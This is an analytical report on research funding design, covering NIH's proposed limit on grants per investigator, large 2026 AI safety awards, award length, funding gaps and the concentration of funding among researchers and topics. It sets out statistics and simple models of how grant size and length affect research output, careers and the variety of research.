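In June 2026 NIH proposed limiting how many research project grants one investigator can lead at once, and asked whether the limit should be two, three or four. The table gives the estimates in NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) and the share of investigators above each limit in fiscal 2025.

| Limit | Investigators above the limit | Money available for other grants | Share of project grant money | Grants for other investigators |
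|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grants | 1.2% | $1.28 billion | 4.8% | 1,900 |
| 3 grants | 3.6% | $2.04 billion | 7.7% | 3,020 |
| 2 grants | 10.7% | $3.53 billion | 13.3% | 5,230 |

The last column counts grants, at about $675,000 each, so the number of additional people would be lower if some received more than one. NIH's preferred plan would move the money gradually. An investigator above the limit would have to give up one grant each time they renewed another, and could not accept a new one without getting down to the limit. NIH also described a faster version, which would bring everyone within the limit in a year.

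NIH cites five studies of diminishing returns. It also cites research in which larger teams did less innovative work and their junior members had worse careers, and suggests that leaders cannot supervise very large groups well. Bergstrom's objection to the 2017 plan applies here too. A person's fourth grant may produce less than their first but still more than a first grant to the next applicant in line. NIH estimates how much money a limit would move, but not how much more research it would produce.

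NIH also argues that a limit would spread money across more regions and institutions, support early-career researchers and let scientists test more ideas. These arguments don't depend on how research output changes with award size. Bergstrom likewise thought NIH could reasonably have defended the earlier plan as a way to explore a broader range of approaches.

The proposal drew nearly 3,300 responses. According to NIH, about 40% opposed it, 32% had mixed views and 27% supported it. Respondents chose to take part, so these shares do not represent scientists in general. Opinion was less divided on the details than these totals suggest. A third of opponents chose a limit of four when they stated a preference, and roughly two thirds of all respondents named some limit.

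Opponents argued that the number of grants a researcher holds is a poor measure of how much money they have or how well they can manage it. They also feared that the limit would harm productive laboratories, and that senior researchers might stop including junior colleagues as joint leaders because shared grants would count toward it. Respondents on all sides worried that investigators would put a colleague's name on a grant and keep control of the work. NIH's plan makes this possible by letting an institution keep a grant if it changes the named investigator.

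Another shared worry was that investigators would combine their work into fewer, larger applications. This seems likely. A limit of two grants per person would restrict someone with three small exploratory grants but not someone with two multimillion-dollar team grants, so it could lead to fewer but larger awards.

Around 750 respondents asked NIH to limit dollars instead. A dollar limit fits the evidence better, since the studies of diminishing returns mostly measure money. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* proposed a minimum and a maximum for each researcher, arguing that output peaks at around $400,000 of funding a year. That figure relies on comparisons between investigators, so selection may have distorted it.

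A dollar limit would still need exceptions for expensive research such as clinical trials. It would also have to specify whether overhead counts, because universities charge very different rates for it. A peer reviewer of *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* objected that a limit on total costs would allow researchers at some institutions less money for their own work than researchers elsewhere. Counting only direct research costs would avoid this. NIH already has a milder measure, an additional review for applicants who hold more than $1 million in grants. Around 700 respondents wanted NIH to enforce its existing checks for overlap between grants, which would not require a fixed limit either.

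NIH had not adopted a limit when it published its summary of the responses. It said the comments would inform its next steps but gave no date for a decision.

### The case for large awards in AI safety

Coefficient Giving's 2026 awards to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI are far larger than most grants in these studies. Resolution, which the research group Timaeus merged into, says its $160 million consists of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Redwood, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they try to cause harm, is to receive more than $35 million a year for two years. Epoch, which tracks and forecasts progress in AI, is to receive about $23 million a year for three years.

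Epoch's award is more than double its support from Coefficient Giving over the previous four years combined, so its annual support will grow to at least 2.7 times the earlier level. Coefficient Giving says Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. If Epoch does so, the extra money will pay for staff and programmes at about the same rate as before, but the larger organisation may not produce three times as much useful research.

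Computing costs most clearly distinguish AI safety from most of the research in these studies. Resolution plans to pay for AI models that help with mathematical reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. If AI models can do a growing share of the research, an organisation can expand without hiring many more people, and the difficulty of supervising a large team may matter less. But someone still has to check the results, so a shortage of good researchers could limit how much research an organisation could produce with a much larger computing budget.

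Research groups can sometimes meet their computing needs without a large award. They can rent processors for the length of an experiment, or a funder can pay for a shared pool, as the Center for AI Safety does for Schmidt Sciences' grantees. A large award makes more sense when a team needs heavy computing for years and has to plan around it.

Higher salaries also raise the cost of each researcher. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally do, although it will not match the equity that leading AI companies offer. Higher pay increases the amount of safety research if it attracts people who would otherwise have worked on something else. If it mainly attracts staff from other safety organisations, Resolution's gain is partly offset by their losses. Similarly, raises for existing staff help only if those people would otherwise have left or done less.

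Resolution also argues that it needs a critical mass of strong researchers in related areas who can work closely together. The research on group size gives only limited support for an award of this size. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overhead, a group of five to eight would cost $2.5 million to $4 million a year, while Redwood's award would pay for about 70 researchers. An organisation can contain several groups that benefit from one another, but evidence that a group needs at least five to eight people does not show that an organisation should have several groups.

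Urgency is probably the most important part of Coefficient Giving's case. Because very powerful AI may be close and hiring and planning take time, it thinks giving an organisation money now is worth more than giving it in two years. If so, a funder should accept lower returns per dollar to get results sooner. Suppose an extra $1 million would produce half as much research as the first. Spending it now would still be better than saving it if waiting meant a 60% chance that the research would come too late.

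Urgency alone is a reason to spend more money now, but not to give it to a few organisations. It favours large awards when good alternatives are scarce or the funder lacks the staff to assess them. Coefficient Giving is short of staff and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Existing organisations can also start spending sooner than new ones, which helps explain the awards to Redwood and Epoch. That argument is weaker for Resolution, which still has to hire many of its researchers.

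Large awards may also let funders distribute money faster. Resolution says six weeks passed between its first conversation with Coefficient Giving and confirmation of the grant. Giving away $160 million in small grants would have taken far longer, but more realistic alternatives were several awards of $5 million to $30 million to other teams, or a smaller first award to Resolution with more money to follow.

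These three awards, all from 2026, show that Coefficient Giving will pay for very fast growth and that some organisations have plans on that scale. There has been little time to see whether the money produces more research than smaller awards would have. Coefficient Giving also picked Redwood and Epoch partly for their strong records, so good work from them in 2028 would not by itself show that they needed this much money.

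The condition on Resolution's last $52 million protects Coefficient Giving if hiring goes badly or Resolution needs less computing than planned, but it does not test whether the research is succeeding. Such a test would be difficult because Resolution hopes to find either more reliable ways to align AI or evidence of why this is hard, and the second result could look much like a lack of progress.

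A better test would compare each organisation's work before and after its expansion with the work of similar organisations that grew less. Redwood and Epoch are easier to assess than Resolution because both have several years of earlier work. Outside experts could judge a sample of the work without knowing which organisation produced it, and count the money and computing behind it. Even a careful comparison of only three recipients would give weak evidence about large awards in general. But Coefficient Giving made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026, so the comparison could include many more recipients.

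## Award length, research careers and the number of researchers

A grant can be large because it pays more each year or because it lasts longer. Supporters of long grants argue that researchers with several years of secure funding will try ideas that might fail. The best-known evidence comes from American biomedicine, where the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, funds some scientists for unusually long periods and is unusually tolerant of failure.

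### Long awards and risky research

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with similar scientists who depended mainly on NIH funding. HHMI typically appoints investigators for five years and renews them at least once. The first review is lenient, and investigators who lose the appointment still get two more years of funding. They can also change projects when they like. An NIH R01 grant usually lasts three to five years and pays for a defined project, and NIH is much less forgiving of failure in renewal decisions.

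A scientist who needs results within three years has a reason to avoid work that might take five. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop the riskiest of his three projects. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway and later shared a Nobel Prize for the result, but he wrote that his funding would have ended if the project had not worked in time. His case illustrates the pressure of a short grant, although he took the risk on an ordinary NIH grant.

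HHMI picks people with outstanding records, so the average NIH grantee would be a poor comparison. Azoulay and colleagues took the 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 who had not left voluntarily and compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed NIH grants. The study estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from their highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, degree and type of laboratory, and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators. It dropped 49 scientists who had no good counterpart in the other group.

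In the preferred estimates, which compare how much each group's output changed after the appointments, HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 97% more papers in the top 1% for citations. They also had 35% more "flops", meaning papers cited less than anything they had published before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues see the flops as a sign of risk-taking, because simply picking rising stars would not be expected to produce more of them.

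The rise in flops is weaker evidence of exploration than it seems, because the investigators also published more papers overall. When both are estimated the same way, total papers rose by about 26% and flops by 31% to 37%, so flops were only slightly more common per paper. The investigators' choice of topics is better evidence. Their papers used newer keywords than the comparison group's and overlapped less with their own earlier work.

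The two groups produced about the same amount for the first three years after the appointments. The HHMI investigators produced more only after four or five years, so a funder that judged the programme at year three would have seen no benefit.

The study cannot show how much of the difference came from award length, because HHMI investigators also had more money, more freedom, better feedback and a prestigious title. They published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. Azoulay and colleagues think prestige mattered little, because an appointment barely raised citations to an investigator's older papers. But HHMI laboratories may have attracted better trainees. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of early-career prizes, while the 393 scientists in the comparison group trained 90. HHMI's committee may also have recognised scientists as adventurous before their publications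 showed it.

Interviews in Copenhagen have a similar problem. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* (Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen, 2022) draws on interviews with five biomedical scientists in centres with ten-year foundation grants and five in a department that relied on university money and smaller project grants. Unlike the centre scientists, those in the department tended to struggle for funding. However, the centre scientists acknowledged working in areas the main funders favoured, which would have helped them whatever the length of their grants.

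### What professors would do with more time

A survey can vary award length while holding everything else constant. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered 4,175 American professors a hypothetical grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the amount and length chosen at random. Each professor picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would allow. The list included riskier projects, faster work and more accurate work.

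Grant length made little difference. Doubling it lowered the share of professors who chose faster work by about four percentage points, from an average of 36%. It had no clear effect on risk-taking overall, though the effect was about seven points larger for professors with tenure than for those without. Professors without tenure may face a tenure decision before a longer grant could produce results. Myers and Tham calculate that a realistic change of 15% to 30% in a grant's terms would shift any of these choices by only one or two points.

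These are stated intentions, and only about 3% of the professors who received the survey completed it, although they resembled the others in funding and publications. The results are still compatible with the HHMI study, because HHMI investigators had tenure or were close to it, and their awards differed from NIH grants in much more than length.

Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for a longer grant. They modelled the value of a grant as *A*^γ × *D*^(1 − γ), where *A* is its total amount, *D* is its length in years and γ is the weight researchers put on money. They estimated γ at 0.77 from the answers. For a grant of average size and length in the survey, a professor would give up about $57,000, or 7% of the grant, for one more year. By the same formula, a professor with $600,000 over three years would accept about $486,000 over six years instead.

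This is probably a poor guide to what an independent AI safety researcher wants. The professors earned $157,000 a year on average, only about $25,000 from grants, and 59% had tenure. For them, a longer grant mostly means a later deadline for spending the money. A researcher who lives on a grant needs it to cover each year's salary, and an extra year at full pay means an extra year of employment.

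### Headcount and turnover

A budget of $40 million a year supports 200 researchers if each costs $200,000 a year, including overhead and computing, but only 100 if each costs $400,000. Salary alone can account for much of the $400,000. Survival and Flourishing Corp, for example, advertises engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 a year, according to Manifund.

Award length does not change this headcount if the annual cost stays the same, but it can change how long people stay. Suppose each grant lasts *L* years and the funder renews it with probability *r*. A researcher then holds an average of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) grants and stays for an average of *L*/(1 − *r*) years. To keep *N* researchers, a field needs *N*(1 − *r*)/*L* new ones each year.

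| Award length | Chance of renewal | Average stay | Entrants needed each year for a field of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 2 years | 50 |
| 2 years | 50% | 4 years | 25 |
| 3 years | 50% | 6 years | 17 |
| 1 year | 79% | 4.8 years | 21 |
| 1 year | 83% | 6 years | 17 |

The first three rows exaggerate the benefit of long awards because they assume that a funder is no more likely to renew a one-year grant than a three-year grant. A funder that renewed half of its one-year grants would lose seven eighths of its researchers within three years. If it renewed 79% of them, half of the researchers would remain after three years, as with three-year grants, and the average stay would be only about a year shorter.

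The formula also assumes that everyone has the same chance of renewal each time, that people leave only when a grant ends, and that there is no gap between grants. The chance of renewal can change from one review to the next. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remaining ones at the second, so an investigator on five-year terms could expect about 12 years of support over the first three terms. In AI safety, people who lose a grant can often take a job at a company or research organisation, so they may stay in the field after the funder stops supporting them.

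High turnover reduces the time spent on research if newcomers take time to become productive. If each newcomer needs six months of training, a field of 100 researchers with 50 entrants a year loses 25 researcher-years annually, compared with about eight if it has 17 entrants. But low turnover in a field of fixed size means fewer openings. In the table, 33 fewer people enter the field each year under three-year grants than under one-year grants, and some of those people might have been better than the researchers who stayed.

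A growing field needs additional entrants whatever the length of its awards. A field of 100 researchers growing at 25% a year needs 25 new people that year, in addition to replacements for those who leave. With three-year grants and a 50% chance of renewal, growth would account for more of the entrants than turnover.

### The size of the AI safety workforce

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on other work such as governance. He estimated that about 300 people worked on technical research in 2022, which implies growth of around 26% a year. Such counts depend on which organisations and jobs qualify as AI safety, and this one predates the large awards of 2026.

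At $400,000 each, the estimated 2025 workforce of 1,100 people would cost $440 million a year. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion in 2026. If all of it went to awards averaging two years, it would support 1,250 people at the same annual cost per person, more than the 2025 workforce. But some of the money goes to computing, training programmes and events, and AI companies pay their own safety staff. Even so, a large funder that has more trouble finding good researchers than money can reasonably pay more to keep one.

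Smaller funders can support few researchers. The Transformative AI Fund's expected $4 million for 2026 would pay for only 10 researcher-years at $400,000 each, or 40 at $100,000.

Awards to organisations generally last longer than awards to individuals. Coefficient Giving's awards to Redwood Research and Epoch AI run for two and three years, whereas stipends typically last months. The Long-Term Future Fund's mean grant of roughly $43,000 would cover about three months at the $160,000 that Schmidt Sciences offers its fellows for 2027. Many recipients lived on much less, and some grants paid for projects instead of salaries, but grants of this size don't last long enough for most people to build a career on them.

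An organisation can also offer its staff more security than its grants provide, because it can hold reserves, move people between projects and combine awards that end at different times. An individual with one grant has none of these protections.

### Gaps between grants

Even researchers who win a renewal can lose staff if it arrives late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked university payroll data to tax and census records to follow people in laboratories whose R01 renewals came more than 30 days late. It compared changes in their employment with changes among people in laboratories without a funding gap.

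In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap raised the probability that a person was no longer working in the US by three percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of those who stopped working in the US because of a gap appear to have left the country for good, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. People who kept working in the US earned 20% less than their counterparts in laboratories without a gap.

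Tham and colleagues found no such effect in laboratories with several grants, presumably because the other grants could cover salaries. This is a good reason to give an organisation more than one source of money. If each of two grants had a 20% chance of a late renewal and the delays were independent, both would be late only 4% of the time. Two grants from the same funder would give less protection, because one administrative problem could delay both.

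Shorter awards create more opportunities for funding gaps. Over six years, a researcher needs five renewals on one-year grants but only one on three-year grants. If each renewal has a 20% chance of delay, the chance of at least one gap is 67% with one-year grants and 20% with three-year grants.

*US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, counts 1,319 fewer R01s in 2025 than NIH would normally have awarded. Some of the laboratories that missed out probably had no other grant. Losing a grant altogether is worse than waiting for it, so the study of late renewals may understate the effect on their staff.

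AI safety funders can also be slow. SFF closed its 2026 main round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. Someone on a 12-month grant would have had to apply little more than halfway through the grant to hear back before it ended, though SFF's Speculation Grants can fill some gaps. Lightcone Commons closed its first round on 23 August and had published no results by 1 November, according to Manifund, although at least one applicant had announced an award. It hopes to cut its average decision time to two or three weeks.

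A renewal also depends on the funder still making grants. When the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure, it set aside around $2.8 million for existing applicants and longtermist projects. Even grantees who had done good work had to find a new funder if they wanted another year of support.

### Narrow wins and near misses

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examines how one early success affects a researcher's career. The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring further success. The study compares applicants who fell just above and just below the funding line for the Veni, a Dutch grant for early-career researchers. Small differences between reviewers' scores can decide who is funded, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to the grant.

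Applicants just below the funding line won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it, according to The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*. This was partly because the unsuccessful applicants applied for fewer grants afterwards. By the start of 2018, applicants who had narrowly won grants in the 2000 to 2008 rounds were 50% more likely to be professors than those who had narrowly missed out, according to Bol's *Inequality in science funding* (2018).

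Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, seem to find the opposite. They studied young scientists whose R01 applications fell just above or below NIH's funding line. Those who narrowly missed were more likely to disappear from the NIH system, but those who stayed later produced more highly cited work than the narrow winners. Wang and colleagues suggest that the setback itself improved the work of those who persevered.

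Bol and colleagues' funding comparison includes people who stopped applying, whereas the other study's finding about highly cited work covers only people who persisted. If weaker researchers are more likely to give up after a rejection, those who persist will look better on average even if none of them has improved.

Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses. In each group, half will write four highly cited papers each and half will write two, with or without a grant. If 20 winners stop applying for reasons unrelated to their ability, the remaining 80 still average three papers. If 40 near misses stop applying, all from the weaker half, the remaining 60 average about 3.7. The near misses' average is higher only because rejection drove away weaker researchers.

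Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing the least-cited winners until the two groups were equally likely to remain, and the near misses still did better. In the example, that correction would remove 20 of the weaker winners and raise the winners' average to 3.3, still below 3.7. The correction falls short because some strong winners had already left for unrelated reasons. Rejection may have a real benefit, but a funder would be unwise to reject good applicants in the hope of improving them.

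It would be more useful to stop good applicants who narrowly miss funding from giving up. Bol suggests that funders contact them and encourage them to apply again, which costs very little. In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 58 proposals that did not receive funding, so funders could start with those applicants. Bol also raises the possibility of giving smaller grants to more young researchers. The Dutch results partly support this, because a first grant seems to matter a great deal to a career, but they do not show whether half a grant would have had the same effect.

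### How long awards in AI safety should be

The main argument for short awards is that AI is changing quickly. A research plan from 2026 may be obsolete by 2028, and a funder that has committed its money for five years cannot easily move it to a more urgent problem. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks it may, the later years of a long award could come too late to matter. Extra output like that of the HHMI investigators, which appeared only after four or five years, would also come too late.

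Coefficient Giving is uncertain about this timing. One of its teams plans specifically for the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different possible dates. It considers most of its work worthwhile even if very powerful AI is further away. It also expects more philanthropic money to enter the field. That money could go to new priorities, so long commitments made today would limit flexibility less, though nobody knows how much will arrive or when.

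Long awards also don't have to tie researchers to a fixed plan. HHMI commits to a person for years and lets them change direction within weeks. A similar award in AI safety would let a researcher respond to a new model or a new risk without asking permission. The funder still couldn't move the money to someone else, so such awards suit researchers whose judgement it already trusts.

Longer commitments matter most for people with good jobs to leave. Coefficient Giving hopes that staff at the leading AI companies will start their own safety projects, and anyone who does so gives up a secure and often very high income. If they take an award with a 50% chance of renewal and would need six months to find another job, their expected loss is three months' pay per award. To compensate, the funder would have to pay 25% more on a one-year award but only about 8% more on a three-year award. Someone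 hiring a team has a stronger reason to want a long award, because each new employee faces the same risk.

A funder could offer some of this security without committing to three years of funding. It could decide on renewals well before each award ends, or pay people for a few months if it does not renew, much as HHMI does for two years. With one-year awards and a 50% renewal rate, six months' pay for those who are not renewed would cost an average of three months' pay per award. That would protect people from a sudden loss of income and still let the funder reallocate most of the money. But it would not reduce turnover, and a team that needs three years for its work would still have to plan around a yearly decision.

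## Effects of concentrated awards on the variety of research

A funder that makes fewer awards usually supports fewer approaches to a problem, which matters most when nobody knows which approach will work. But the number of awards is only a rough guide to the variety of research, because one large award can pay for several lines of research and a hundred small ones can all pay for the same one.

### Dividing effort among approaches

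In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher explained why a research community can do better if some members work on an approach that everyone thinks is less promising. He imagined chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule, either by analysing crystals with X-rays or by guessing and building models. Each method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, but each extra person usually adds less than the one before.

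Suppose ten chemists have a 50% chance of success if they all use X-rays. If three of them switch to building models, the X-ray method's chance falls only to 47%, and model-building has a 19% chance. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works rises to 57%.

If each chemist chose the method most likely to succeed, all ten would use X-rays. Kitcher argued that ambition can prevent this. When all ten use X-rays, each has about a 5% chance of getting the credit, while a chemist working alone on models might have a 9% chance. Ambitious chemists therefore switch to models until switching no longer improves their chances.

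Grant panels can remove the incentive to try neglected methods, since researchers gain nothing from a method they can't get money to try. A panel that scores each application separately and funds the highest scores may put all its money into the most promising method. Aagaard, in *Time to break concentration*, recommends that funders judge their grants together as a portfolio.

A community can also drop a good approach too early. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods with unknown success rates. Each scientist used whichever method currently looked better and shared the results with colleagues. Once everyone had dropped a method, nobody collected new evidence about it, so the mistake could be permanent. Communities in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled on a method faster than less connected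 ones, but they chose the worse method more often.

Suppose an old method works in 50% of trials and a new one in 55%, but nobody knows the new method's rate yet. In 20 trials, the new method has about a 25% chance of succeeding fewer than ten times. If the whole field relies on that one test, it has a 25% chance of dropping the better method. If four groups each run their own 20 trials and judge only by their own results, the chance that all four drop it is 0.4%.

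Zollman uses research on stomach ulcers as a historical example. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 biopsies found no bacteria, and most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found one in the 1980s.

Separate groups also have drawbacks. In Zollman's simulations, scientists who were both stubborn and poorly informed about each other's work took a very long time to agree. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data and two methods of similar quality. AI safety is probably such a case, because the field is small and researchers often disagree about what a result means.

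### An example with ten approaches

Suppose a funder can give a tenth of its budget to each of ten approaches or all of it to one. Each approach has a 10% chance of working with a small award and a 20% chance with full funding. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail with small awards is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Under these assumptions, ten small awards give the funder about a 65% chance of at least one success, compared with 20% for one large award.

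| What the funder supports | Chance for each approach | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| One approach with the full budget | 20% | 20% |
| Ten independent approaches | 10% | 65% |
| Ten independent approaches, with awards too small to finish most of the work | 1% | 10% |
| Five independent approaches, with awards twice as large | 10% | 41% |
| Ten approaches that share an assumption with a 50% chance of being true | 10% | 45% |
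| Ten approaches that share an assumption with a 20% chance of being true | 10% | 20% |
| One good approach and nine weak ones | 10% for one, 1% for the rest | 18% |

Small awards lose their advantage if they are too small to finish the work. Ten small awards are less likely to produce a success than the single large award once each one's chance of success falls below about 2.2%. But even then, the funder may not have to put the whole budget into one award. If an approach needs a fifth of the budget to have a 10% chance of success, five awards of that size give a 41% chance of at least one success, about twice that of the single award.

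A flaw shared by several approaches is harder to fix by changing the size of awards. Ten ways of monitoring an AI model might all assume that the reasoning it writes down is the reasoning behind its answers. If that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each approach works 20% of the time when it is, each has a 10% chance overall. But the approaches tend to fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 45%, instead of the 65% it would be if their results were independent. If the assumption has only a 20% chance of being true, the chance of success cannot exceed 20%, however many approaches depend on it.

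### Concentration by person and topic

Denmark has some of the most complete figures on who gets competitive grants and for what. *Koncentration eller spredning?* (Aagaard, Schneider and Andersen, 2019) examined 19,399 grants made to 7,539 recipients from 2004 to 2016, worth 52.9 billion kroner (about €7 billion) in total. The best-funded fifth of recipients got three quarters of the money. More than half of the recipients won only one grant, while the most successful won up to 30, according to Omnibus' *Three-fourths of competitive funding goes to the research elite*.

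Those shares leave out researchers who received nothing. *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (Madsen, 2021) puts the number of eligible researchers at 15,000 or more. If there were 15,000, the top fifth received about 90% of the money. According to Aagaard's figures, the 100 best-funded researchers received just under 100 million kroner each and the next 400 just under 30 million each, so these 500 people received roughly 40% of the total.

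Maria Theresa Norn of DEA, the think tank that published the results, pointed out to Omnibus that more people benefit than the figures show, because a grant's leader also uses it to pay colleagues and junior researchers. She still worries about the diversity of research, because the money tends to go to established groups with particular questions and methods, which junior staff often have to adopt.

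Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that funding was also concentrated in a small set of research areas. According to Madsen, seven of 39 disciplines received 70% of the money, and biology and clinical medicine received by far the most. Among more than 130 disease areas, diabetes received 11% of the funding and breast cancer 7%.

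Disciplines differ in size and cost, so an even split of grant money between them would make no sense. The humanities and social sciences account for 27% of Danish public spending on research and teaching but only 6% of the grant money, partly because laboratory sciences need more materials and rely more on grants to pay staff. A funder's purpose can also affect the split. One of the 15 funders, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, controls a company best known for diabetes drugs.

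Madsen also studied 30,622 grants from seven British research councils between 2005 and 2017, using citations between papers to sort them into 858 topics. A quarter of the topics received 70% of the money and 70% of the grants. This suggests that large awards were not the main reason for the concentration, since they would have given those topics a much larger share of the money than of the grants. The councils funded those topics more often, so replacing large awards with small ones might have changed little.

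The leading topics tended to stay ahead. A typical topic that started in the top quarter for funding was at the 71st percentile a year later and around the 73rd after that, while one from the bottom quarter stayed near the 15th. But funding from five years earlier did not predict more funding now, which Madsen thinks may mean that topics go through shorter cycles of popularity. These results leave out most British grants from the period, because many had no recorded publications that he could use to identify their topics. Some of the missing grants probably supported unusual projects that failed.

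In both countries, the best-funded researchers were more likely to work on the best-funded topics. About 80% of those at the top of the funding distribution worked on a topic in the top 5%, compared with 20% to 30% of those at the bottom. Part of this pattern is automatic, because topics receive money only through people, and one researcher with 100 million kroner can push a topic into the top 5%.

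Funders can earmark money to attract researchers to a neglected topic, but the effect may not last. Madsen compared British researchers whose grants addressed a council's priorities with similar researchers whose grants did not. Those with priority grants moved further from their earlier topics during the grant, but afterwards they returned to research like their earlier work as much as the others did. A funder that wants computer scientists to take up an AI safety topic permanently may therefore need to keep funding it.

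### Gender and institutions

Women make up 40% of Danish researchers and 34% of grant recipients, but they received 22% of the money, according to Omnibus. The average female recipient therefore got about 55% as much as the average male recipient. The gap is due more to women receiving less money each than to their being less likely to receive a grant. Only 16 of the 100 best-funded researchers were women.

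Madsen calls this a clear case of gender bias, but the totals alone are not enough to prove it. Norn points out that most of the money goes to engineering and science, where more of the staff are men, and that men hold more of the senior posts. Either way, the share of women falls as the amount per researcher rises, so moving money from the best-funded researchers to everyone else would probably increase women's share of the funding even if reviewers' judgments stayed the same.

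In several countries, around 10% of researchers and institutions receive about 40% of grant money, according to Madsen. Research by Katz and Matter, cited by Aagaard and colleagues, found that a small group of investigators and institutes took a growing share of NIH funding between 1985 and 2015. A variety of institutions can protect the variety of ideas if universities have different traditions, but not if they all hire from the same few laboratories.

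### Small and large teams

Larger awards often pay for larger teams, which may do a different kind of research. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 and measured whether each replaced earlier work or built on it.

A paper's disruption score is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite it and at least one of its references, and *c* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. A score near 1 means later authors treat the paper as a new starting point, and a score near −1 means they cite it together with the work it builds on.

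Wu and colleagues found that small teams produced more disruptive work. As team size rose from one to 50, disruption scores fell by about 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. The pattern was similar when the same people worked in teams of different sizes, so a preference for small teams among original researchers does not fully explain it. But small teams whose papers acknowledged money from large government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers, or applicants who try to please them, may be responsible. If so, a funder that chooses recipients in the usual way cannot get disruptive work just by making small awards.

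Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) have since questioned the score in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, pointing out that reference lists have grown longer. The more references a paper has, the more chances later authors have to cite one of them, which lowers the paper's score whether or not it is original. In their analysis, the link between team size and disruption was very small, and scores rose with team size in teams of eight or more.

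Missing data can also distort the score. If a database has no references for a paper, *b* and *c* are zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) made this criticism of a claim that science has become less disruptive over time. Missing references would also bias comparisons between small and large teams if they were more common in small teams' papers. Small teams may still plausibly explore more, but the size of the effect is too uncertain to justify a particular size of award.

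### Many recipients with the same idea

A funder can spread its money among many people and still support only one idea. For example, the Corrigibility Research Fund's small awards were all for corrigibility, and several supported the fund manager's own approach. Readers can therefore learn little about the variety of topics from the number of awards unless the funder also reports what each one is for.

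Averaging reviewers' scores can narrow the range of funded research further. Suppose three reviewers score proposals out of ten. An unusual proposal gets 9, 9 and 3, an average of 7, and a conventional one gets 8, 7 and 7, an average of 7.3. If the money covers only one, the panel funds the conventional proposal, although two of the three reviewers preferred the unusual one. Letting each reviewer spend part of the budget would give the unusual proposal a chance, but it would also fund more proposals that the rest of the panel had good reasons to reject.

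Some AI safety funders give separate budgets to people with different views. SFF's 2026 round had 12 recommenders in three tracks: Main, Freedom and Fairness. SFF expected the Freedom track to distribute $2 million to $4 million, but according to Manifund it distributed $31.2 million, about half of the round. Another $10.4 million went to choices that SFF attributes to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", presumably an average of the individual recommenders' views. These totals suggest that dividing recommenders into tracks can greatly affect where money goes, but they do not show whether the tracks supported different kinds of research.

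Adding evaluators increases the variety of funded research less if they think alike. Lightcone Commons has 15 evaluators for its first round. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote a book together arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so their judgments about research are unlikely to be independent.

Separate funders can also end up supporting the same recipients. Aagaard argues that when funders define excellence in similar ways and do not know about each other's decisions, they produce more concentration than any of them wants. Funders could prevent this by sharing information about their grants, though sharing opinions about applicants could make it worse. In Zollman's model, a group reaches agreement fastest when all its members see the same evidence.

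### How AI safety divides among agendas

AI safety researchers often use the word "agenda" for a line of work with its own goal and methods. Evaluations test what AI systems can do and how they behave, while interpretability is the study of how models work internally. In theoretical work, researchers try to establish general facts about AI systems, including future ones, often with mathematics.

The best-known figure on the split of funding among research agendas is two years old. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), a LessWrong forum post, found that 68% of the $28 million in technical grants on Open Philanthropy's public list for 2024 was for evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models). Most of these grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks.

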